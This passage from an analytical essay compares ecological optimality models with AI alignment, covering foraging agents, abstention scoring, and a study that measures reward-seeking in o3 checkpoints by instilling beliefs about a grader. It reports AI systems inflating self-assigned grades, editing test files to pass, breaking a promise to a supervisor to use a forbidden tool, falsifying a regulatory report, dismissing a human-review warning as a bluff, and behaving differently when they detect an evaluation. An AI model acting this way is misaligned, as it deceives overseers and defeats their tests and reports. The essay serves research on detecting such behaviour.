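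A fairer test would change nothing about the agent except its world model. DreamerV2, for example, trains partly on imagined sequences of 15 steps, longer than any journey in this world. If anticipation explains its success, its stays should probably get worse when journeys take much longer than 15 steps or when researchers shorten the imagined sequences. Such a test might also help explain why DreamerV2 overstays. Discounting is unlikely to be the main reason, because at DreamerV2's discount rate it lengthens the best stay by less than two steps when journeys are this short.

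Wispinski and colleagues also looked for the mechanism that made their agents leave. Earlier recordings from monkeys in a similar task had found nerve cells whose activity rose during each stay, and rose faster when the monkey was going to leave early. Some units in the artificial networks behaved the same way. When journeys were longer, activity in the monkeys' cells rose more slowly and had further to rise before the monkey left. In the agent the researchers examined most closely, activity had further to rise but did not rise significantly more slowly. The monkeys and the agent both stayed longer when journeys were longer, but apparently through partly different mechanisms.

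This evidence is tentative. The researchers chose units that resembled the monkeys' cells, and in their main example, the correlation between how fast activity rose and when the agent left was only about −0.12. They also did not alter any units to test whether doing so changed when the agent left. They acknowledge that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily decide this way.

Training can also leave rare behavior almost unchanged. Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, trained agents to search for hidden targets by deciding, after each short step, whether to turn or keep going straight. In all but one environment, the best of ten agents found targets faster than the best strategy that theorists had proposed. But every agent started with a 1 percent chance of turning at each step, and in the example the researchers examined, the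 chance of turning after a straight run much longer than 100 steps was still 1 percent when training ended. The agents had rarely gone that far without turning, so training had few opportunities to change what they did at that point. A model that assumed optimal behavior could predict these agents' short runs well and still be wrong about their long ones.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A language model that doesn't know a fact can guess or say that it doesn't know. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. The decision variable is whether to answer, and the currency is the expected score. The main constraint is the system's confidence, p, which is the probability that its best answer is correct. If it answers, its expected score is

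p − c(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A system that maximizes its score should therefore always answer if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 1 point, it should answer only when its confidence is above 0.5, and if the penalty is 3 points, only when its confidence is above 0.75.

For example, suppose a test has 100 questions, and a system has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60 percent on each of 30, and 20 percent on each of the other 30. The table gives its expected total score if it answers every question, only those where its confidence is above 0.5, or only those where it is above 0.75.

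| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers above 0.5 | Answers above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 32 |
| 3 | −60 | 6 | 24 |

Kalai and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why language models give confident but false answers. They point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors. On such tests, a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. They propose that tests should penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can calculate how confident it should be before answering.

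The scoring explanation for why existing systems guess has the same weakness as any explanation offered after seeing the behavior, which is that the behavior could have other causes. Kalai and colleagues discuss one. They argue that pretraining would produce some false statements even if the text contained no errors, because some facts appear too rarely for a language model to learn them. A system that guesses is therefore compatible with both explanations, and researchers have to change the scoring to find out how much it matters.

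A direct test would train copies of one language model with penalties of 0, 1 and 3 points for wrong answers, then give them new questions. If the copies only abstained more often as the penalty rose, that would be weak evidence for the optimality model, because a system that became generally hesitant after losing points would do the same. A more demanding prediction is that the copy trained with a penalty of 1 should answer questions it has a 60 percent chance of getting right, while the copy trained with a penalty of 3 should abstain from them.

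Another rival explanation is that training teaches separate habits for separate topics. If a system often gets chemistry questions wrong in training, it might learn to abstain on chemistry without comparing its confidence with a threshold. It could score just as well in training as a system that uses the threshold. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking easy chemistry questions, or by stating in the instructions a penalty that the system never saw in training.

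They would also have to measure confidence separately. Suppose a system trained with a penalty of 3 still answers questions on which it is right only 60 percent of the time, losing 0.6 points per question on average. It may overestimate its chance of being right as 80 percent, or its estimate may be accurate and its learned threshold too low. The same problem arises with the bird that stays too long because it misjudges travel time. One way to estimate the system's actual chance of being right is to make it answer a separate set of similar questions, without letting it abstain, and count how many it gets right.

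Even a successful training process might not produce exact thresholds. If every level of confidence between 0 and 1 is equally common and the penalty is 1, a system that uses the best threshold, 0.5, earns an average of 0.25 points per question. One that uses 0.6 earns 0.24, or 4 percent less. With a penalty of 3, a system that uses 0.85 instead of the best threshold, 0.75, earns 16 percent less. Training should therefore set the threshold more precisely when the penalty is heavier, another prediction researchers could check.

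*Why Language Models Hallucinate* supports its proposal with mathematics and a review of existing tests, not with a training experiment of this kind. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) ran a training experiment that varied whether a language model's reward depended on its assessment of its own answers. They trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarize news stories. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded its answer the same way, but the reward depended only on an outside measure of quality.

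Their prediction came from a short argument about what is optimal. If a system can always get the full reward of 1 by giving itself top marks, and honest work earns at most r on average, then giving itself top marks earns at least 1 − r more on average. The results matched this prediction best on summaries, where self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on average when the grades determined the reward. One of the language models earned rewards of about 0.95 for summaries that scored about 0.05.

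When grades did not affect the reward, they still exceeded the measured quality of summaries by about 0.55. Africa and Ting call this baseline overconfidence, but it may partly reflect their measure of quality, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can therefore score badly. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because both used the same measure. Some of that difference probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades, since the reward gave the language model no incentive to keep writing good ones.

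The other language model still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable systems may treat doing the task and inflating grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in that condition, so the model may have kept its skill only because training did not select against it.

Neither language model could abstain, and wrong answers carried no separate penalty, so the experiment does not test the threshold. It does show one difficulty with such a test. If a system's reported confidence affects its reward, training shapes the report too, so researchers cannot use it as an independent measurement of the constraint.

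### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what language models believe. They further trained copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing. A second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI systems behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

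The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a language model might not believe it or might take it for a test. They always set the grader's preference against somebody else's because, in early trials where they changed beliefs about one party at a time, the models often concluded that other parties wanted the same thing. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and used them. Similarly, a model that starts using list comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them might be trying to please the user.

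Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the grader gap as the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the opposing party and "rate" is the proportion of outputs that have the feature. If the language model uses list comprehensions 90 percent of the time in the first copy and 30 percent in the second, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that tends to use list comprehensions anyway would use them more in both copies, so that tendency largely cancels out. But a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it follows each of them half the time.

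Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers predicted that the grader gap would grow during training. Besides the grader and the leadership, they used the preferences of users and a fictional European law, which gave them six pairs of opposing parties. They also added two features of coding style, quotation marks (single or double) and error handling. Combining the six pairs, the three style features and both versions of each pair gave 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

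On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or the law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks. On the other two, it was weaker, and for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly reversed. The researchers compared log-odds rather than percentages because a feature that already appears in 98 percent of outputs can rise by only 2 percentage points.

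For each pair that included the grader, the researchers calculated a probability of almost exactly 1 that the average gap had grown. This accounts for chance variation in the sampled outputs but not for differences between training runs, and they studied only one run.

A growing gap could also mean that later checkpoints recall the documents better. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint both side with the grader whenever they recall the documents, but the early one recalls them in a fifth of its attempts and the late one in four-fifths. The late checkpoint would show a much larger gap without being more inclined to seek reward. The pairs without the grader do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it recalled the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better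 or reasoned for longer, and judged that neither adequately explained the trend.

### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style has little to do with alignment, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could not complete its coding task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

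| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. Teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while teaching it the opposite made it keep its promise almost every time. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, regardless of who was described as wanting it.

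In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, made the promise and used the forbidden tool anyway. The researchers say they chose their transcripts as illustrations, so this one shows that such reasoning occurs but doesn't show how often.

A second test checked whether the language model would falsify figures in a regulatory report when honest reporting had bad consequences for it. Again, the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to the promise test, which closely resembled situations in the documents. But in both honesty tests, the only conflict was between the grader and the leadership, so they do not show whether the late checkpoint would have responded as strongly to a conflict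 between, for instance, the leadership and users.

### Does the grader gap measure reward-seeking?

To check the method, the researchers needed language models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a publicly released OpenAI language model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor when users wanted the opposite. But on the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average.

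Højmark and colleagues attribute this miss to the copy rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had been less effective than the other two kinds. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after the miss. The gap did move toward users compared with the original, as it should have. This suggests that a change in the gap is better evidence than its sign, so the finding that o3 increasingly favored the grader is more secure than the finding that any one checkpoint favored the grader over users.

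The other check used two language models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores by cheating. The models had learned to edit the files containing the tests of their code. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so they could not have designed the models to suit their method. The average grader gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks rose from 33 points to 86 in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 points to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. This difference is consistent with Redwood's earlier report that the gpt-oss-120b version seemed to have absorbed its training more strongly.

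The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the language models also began to follow the grader's taste in coding style. But nobody knows from other evidence how strongly either model seeks reward, so this check is weaker than the one with known preferences. The researchers also compared each reward-hacker with the original language model, not with a copy trained for equally long on tests it could not cheat, so some of the rise may come from additional reinforcement learning on code rather than from cheating.

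Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the training procedure extensively before they got reliable results. If they found no gap in a new language model, they could not easily tell whether the model did not seek reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Most of their tests were short programming tasks, and they caution that models may recall the documents less reliably in longer and more complex work.

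### Reward as an end or a means

A large grader gap does not show why a language model follows its grader. A model that values high scores for their own sake would break its promise if it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task. A model trying to protect some other goal would do the same if it also expected developers to retrain it for low scores. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish these cases. Redwood Research describes further possibilities, including a system whose goal is for training to reinforce each of its actions.

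Researchers had already argued about this distinction when discussing *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an earlier experiment on o3 checkpoints. The model received a simple instruction and a hint that a different output would earn reward. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released version of o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that following the hint would be misaligned, or warned that a human would review its reasoning.

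One commenter argued that only a language model that cares about reward in the current task would behave this way. As in the honest tests of the behavioral selection model, a schemer or an influence-seeker would have a strong reason not to reveal its misalignment for such a small gain.

The experimenter who replied thought the evidence could not settle the matter. The checkpoint had not yet gone through safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. A power-seeking system might rely on a general habit of seeking reward because that had worked so well in training. It might also reason, perhaps correctly, that developers would not do extensive retraining over a toy problem. The checkpoint's written reasoning did not help much, because it contained so many theories about the test's purpose that it could support almost any interpretation. In some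 cases, the checkpoint decided the threat of human review was a bluff.

The commenter still thought taking the reward would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. Whether it would be depends on what the checkpoint expected developers to do if they caught it, which the experiment did not control.

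## Where does the comparison with ecology break down?

Ecologists could not have run most of the experiments in the previous section. They cannot set how strongly a starling discounts the future, or raise two starlings that differ only in what they believe about their keeper. AI researchers can control such things, which lets them test optimality models better than ecologists can. Other differences make it harder to infer a system's goals from its training. The largest is that foraging models are used to predict behavior in the conditions where selection acted, while alignment arguments are usually about behavior in other conditions.

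### What AI researchers can measure and repeat

Developers know exactly what reinforcement learning rewarded, whereas ecologists have to argue for their choice of currency. But even a complete log of rewards covers only part of the selection that shaped a released system. Pretraining shaped it first, with a different objective, and developers' judgments and customers' choices influence which versions stay in use. Text about earlier AI systems also ends up in the pretraining data of later ones.

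AI researchers can also repeat training with one factor changed, whereas starlings evolved once. This is a great advantage when studying small language models, but the largest training runs are so expensive that developers do few of them and outside researchers do none. Evidence about large models therefore often comes from a single run, as in the grader-gap study of o3. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, and repeating the small experiments doesn't show whether they do.

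The third advantage is that researchers can examine and alter a system's internal computations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into components and found one that was more active after this training. Strengthening that component increased the misaligned behavior, and suppressing it reduced the behavior. This is better evidence about a mechanism than Wispinski and colleagues have for their foraging agents, because they recorded the activity of the agents' internal units without altering it.

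However, the method may find some mechanisms more easily than others. The component in GPT-4o had existed since pretraining, where it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues warn that components left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a system learns later. If so, researchers would tend to overlook mechanisms that reinforcement learning created, which could include reward-seeking.

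### A short training run with a long past

An optimality model assumes that selection has had time to bring a trait close to the best available. Reinforcement learning stops when the developer runs out of money or chooses not to continue, and it starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate a wide variety of human writing. The trained model's behavior could therefore depend more on that starting point than on the reward.

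Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, defend an account of this kind, called the persona selection model. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting what the people in it will say and do. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would respond that way, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

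This would explain a surprising result from Betley and colleagues. They trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. Training on the same code does not produce this broad misalignment if the request in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, and an obliging programmer would write insecure code if asked.

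A calculation shows how much difference the request could make. Suppose a language model initially gives the Assistant a 90 percent chance of being competent and helpful, a 9 percent chance of being careless and a 1 percent chance of being malicious. Without being asked, these characters would write a security flaw 1, 30 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. If someone asks for a flaw, all three are equally likely to write one. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the observed behavior, and scaling the results to add up to 100 percent, gives the following:

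| Character | Before training | After one unrequested flaw | After two unrequested flaws | After two requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 90% | 21% | Under 1% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 64% | 69% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 14% | 31% | 1% |

Training does not actually perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as pure updating on evidence is probably too strong. In this example, though, a grader that scored only the code would give requested and unrequested flaws the same score, so an account of selection based only on those scores would predict the same system from both. The persona selection model correctly predicts different systems. But the experiments trained the models on example answers, so they are more direct evidence of how training generalizes than of what a grader selects in reinforcement learning.

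The two accounts can also be combined. The persona selection model predicts that the motivations of familiar human and fictional characters start out more likely than others, and this supplies some of the behavioral selection model's "implicit priors".

The view that a language model portrays a character can also be hard to refute. Language models sometimes state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although they can do advanced mathematics. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a language model's failed attempt to portray a competent character. They may be right, but if every humanlike response can be attributed to the character and every strange one to poor portrayal, no response can count against the view. Another of their observations is harder to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the system prefers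 and a harmful one. The system continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. In many variants of this test, the pretrained model underlying the system usually gave both results about equal probability. Later training had affected what the system wrote in the user's voice, not just the Assistant's.

More reinforcement learning could make the persona selection model less accurate. Neural networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so goal-directed behavior can arise without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect larger amounts of later training to create more opportunities for such behavior to arise. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that their account did not become less accurate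 during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training.

Animals also inherit structure from their ancestors. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution turned into wings, flippers and arms without replacing the basic arrangement of bones. An ecologist treats such inherited structure as a constraint and looks for the best option within it. A researcher could study a language model the same way, but the inherited structure would explain much more of the model's behavior than it does of an animal's.

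### Changing one system instead of sorting a population

Natural selection changes how common different kinds of individuals are in a population, whereas gradient methods repeatedly adjust one system. This difference affects how quickly something rare can spread.

If a rare variant leaves 10 percent more offspring than the common one, it grows by 10 percent per generation relative to the common one, however rare it is. In the equation that Barzdukas and colleagues derived for a system that chooses among fixed policies, a policy's proportional growth is slower when the system rarely uses it. Under natural selection, a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about twice as long to make up half the population as one that starts at 1 in 100, while under their equation with two policies, it takes about 93 times as long. Practical training methods modify this rule, so the exact figure will not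 carry over to real systems. Still, researchers who use the phenotypic gambit assume that rare strategies arise often enough for selection to find the best one, and that assumption is riskier for a training run.

In another respect, gradient methods are more powerful than natural selection. They calculate which small changes would raise the reward and make many of them at once, while evolution depends on useful mutations arising. But the same parameters affect behavior in many situations, so an adjustment that helps with coding may also change how a system gives medical advice, even if no reward ever depended on that advice. The same thing happens to Lewens's imaginary animal, whose forelimbs grew because selection lengthened its hind legs.

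These differences matter for a well-known argument about AI safety. Selection favored people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, so training an AI system to meet some criterion may also fail to make it care about that criterion. Critics reply that selection could act only through genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, and no gene could easily encode a wish for genetic fitness, whereas training adjusts the network that makes the decisions. They also point out that what natural selection favors keeps changing, while a developer can reward the same thing throughout training. Dark moths, for example, did better than pale ones when soot covered the trees of industrial England, and worse again when the air became cleaner.

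The replies are good objections to the conclusion, drawn from the human case, that trained systems will probably abandon what they were rewarded for. They don't refute the weaker conclusion that selection by a criterion can produce a mind with other goals. The first reply also supports the argument for reward-seeking, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to pursue, while a language model can know in detail how developers reward it.

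### Breeders and what they can see

Developers decide what to reward, which makes them more like dog breeders than like nature. Boudry and Friederich develop this comparison in *The Selfish Machine*, in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI systems behave selfishly and seek dominance. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many successors they leave, and successors inherit the differences.

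Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions and has still produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because aggressive ones seldom got to breed. The conditions alone do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks's prediction depends on selection that nobody directs, and so far people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and release.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems can be unsafe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Even then, their evolution would not have to be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own development. Competition between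 companies can also have results that none of them chose, even when each company chooses carefully.

The breeding comparison supports using optimality models, since one can ask a breeder what the criterion is. It also exposes a limit that Boudry and Friederich quote from Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." A breeder who keeps only the dogs that stay calm in the show ring is selecting for calmness in the show ring. Their puppies may be calm everywhere, or they may have learned to recognize a show ring and be calm only there.

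Boudry and Friederich consider the AI version of this problem, in which a system understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument risks being circular. The reply works if "selfish" means, as they define it, valuing one's own survival for its own sake. But Carlsmith's schemers need not be selfish in this sense, since almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich set aside arguments of that type at the start of their paper, and they acknowledge that their case does not rule out catastrophic deception, only natural selection as its cause.

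### Systems that recognize a test

An AI system may recognize that it is being tested, work out what the test is for and adjust its behavior accordingly. The great tits in Krebs's conveyor-belt experiment may have noticed that their surroundings were odd, but they had no idea that he was testing a theory of diet.

Marks and colleagues describe a demonstration by Hua and colleagues, who trained a language model on documents claiming that it adds labels called type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The researchers created this behavior on purpose, so the experiment shows that a system can change its behavior based on whether it is being evaluated, but not how often ordinary training leads to this.

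An optimality model can include this ability as a constraint on information. Suppose a system would gain G by misbehaving when it has a real opportunity and lose L by misbehaving in a test. If it thinks the probability of a test is q, misbehaving pays when

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L)

With equal stakes, the threshold is 0.5. A system that behaves well in every test may have nothing to gain from misbehaving, or it may have a lot to gain but recognize every test. The explanations for the bird that stayed 40 seconds in a patch differed in the same way, since one changed the currency and the other changed what the bird knew. To tell the system's two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change q, for example by making a test harder to recognize, and check whether the behavior changes.

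Realistic tests can also affect behavior outside tests. If nine in ten tempting situations are tests and the system cannot tell them from real opportunities, then q is 0.9 in every tempting situation, and misbehaving is worthwhile only if the system stands to gain more than nine times what it would lose. But a system that detects even a slight difference between tests and real use can behave differently in the two, and its test results would then be little evidence of how it behaves once deployed.

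### When a reliable cue stops being reliable

Parker used measurements of dung flies at cow pats, where their ancestors had mated for many generations, to predict how long the flies copulate. By contrast, researchers who predict what an AI system will do with far more power or freedom than it had in training are predicting off-distribution behavior. Ecologists know something about this problem from failures such as evolutionary traps, in which rapid environmental change causes animals to prefer a harmful option to a better one.

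Mayflies live in water until they become adults. The adults live only briefly, mating in swarms, and the females lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, studied females of six species that were laying eggs on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs on the road died.

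Entomologists had suggested that swarms use roads as landmarks, but that does not explain why the females lay eggs there. They had also suggested that wet roads attract the insects by shining like water, but these roads were dry. Kriska and colleagues suspected that the cause was polarization. Light is polarized to the extent that its waves vibrate in one direction across their path more than in others. Light reflected off water or smooth, dark asphalt vibrates mostly horizontally.

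To test this, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed in 30 seconds on a square 10 centimeters across. The table shows totals from 24 such counts of one species on an evening in May 1997. Brightness is relative to the foil.

| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarization | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
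| Matte black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Matte white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |
| Shiny aluminum foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |

The black cloth was as dark as the plastic and the foil was shiny, so neither darkness nor shine alone attracted the insects. Shiny white plastic, made of the same material as the black, attracted almost none on other evenings, so smell is an unlikely explanation. The sheets were all equally warm. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected no longer vibrated horizontally, the mayflies ignored it. Light reflected from dry asphalt was about 31 percent polarized, well below the figure for the plastic but far above that for the cloth.

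Before roads existed, an optimality model that maximized surviving offspring would have predicted that mayflies lay their eggs on water. This would have been right at the creek but wrong at the road, where mayflies also lay eggs and none survive. The model describes what the behavior achieved where it evolved. It doesn't identify which cue the mayflies follow, because at the creek every cue that went with water would have achieved the same thing.

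A biologist who knew that mayflies must rely on some cue could have predicted that a trap was possible, but would have needed to know the cue to predict which surface would be the trap. If mayflies had used brightness, they would have laid their eggs on the foil. If they had used darkness, the black cloth would have attracted as many as the plastic. The cue they use is polarization, which people can hardly see, so a list of cues based on how water looks to a person would have left it out.

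The trap can arise even if selection favored the best rule for the old environment. Suppose that before roads, polarized light misled a female once in 1,000 times, and that checking for real water would have taken 1 percent of her egg-laying time. She would lose 0.1 percent of her eggs by skipping the check and 1 percent by making it, so selection favored skipping it. If roads then make up a fifth of the surfaces that attract her, she loses 20 percent by skipping the check, and the same rule is now a bad one. Similarly, training may remove an AI system's check on whether its answer actually helps the user if the check takes time and hardly ever changes the reward.

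Arboreal mantids infected with a parasitic worm are drawn to horizontally polarized light, which leads them to jump into water, where the adult worm lives. Once biologists knew this cue, they could make predictions about other surfaces. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (2024) reports that infected mantids walked on asphalt roads more often than on cement ones, as expected if asphalt looks like water to them.

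Solar panels are dark and smooth, and aquatic insects lay eggs on them. In *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) predicted that a matte, anti-reflective coating would reduce polarization and so make the panels less attractive to horseflies, mayflies and midges. They were right about horseflies, but midges were attracted to both kinds of panel, and mayflies preferred the matte ones under overcast skies.

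The measurements explain part of this. In sunshine, the coated panels polarized light strongly only from some directions, but under cloud both kinds polarized light enough for insects to detect. The researchers tested the horseflies on sunny days and the other insects in the shade at dusk, so lighting may account for some of the difference between species. Even so, the mayflies' preference for matte panels is surprising if they simply fly to the most polarized surface. Knowing the cue got Száz and colleagues much closer to a correct prediction than knowing about fitness would have, but it wasn't enough. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* notes that it remains unclear how important polarization is to those insects relative to other signs of water.

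Alignment researchers who reason from reward alone are like a biologist who knows only that mayflies need water. Several motivations can earn equal reward in training, just as several cues can indicate water at the creek, and the reward does not show which motivation a system has learned. Language models also respond to cues that people would be unlikely to guess. Marks and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who used an automated search to find strings of apparent gibberish that cause language models to comply with harmful requests.

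A system that plans may escape some traps that catch a mayfly. A mayfly does not stop laying when its eggs dry out, but a system that represents the outcome it is pursuing could notice that a familiar cue no longer leads to that outcome and change its behavior. This would help only if its developers wanted that outcome. A system pursuing reward might use the same ability to find a way of getting reward that no one had anticipated.

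Traps do not always last. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* explains that selection against falling into them should be strong, and cites evidence that city moths have evolved to be less attracted to artificial light. But a trap can persist until a population collapses if the animals have no other way to find what they need. Developers can respond much faster than evolution by retraining a system, provided they notice the failure and are able to correct it. Predicting the failure beforehand requires evidence of what the system responds to when features that occurred together in training appear separately, like the evidence Kriska and colleagues obtained with their plastic and cloth.
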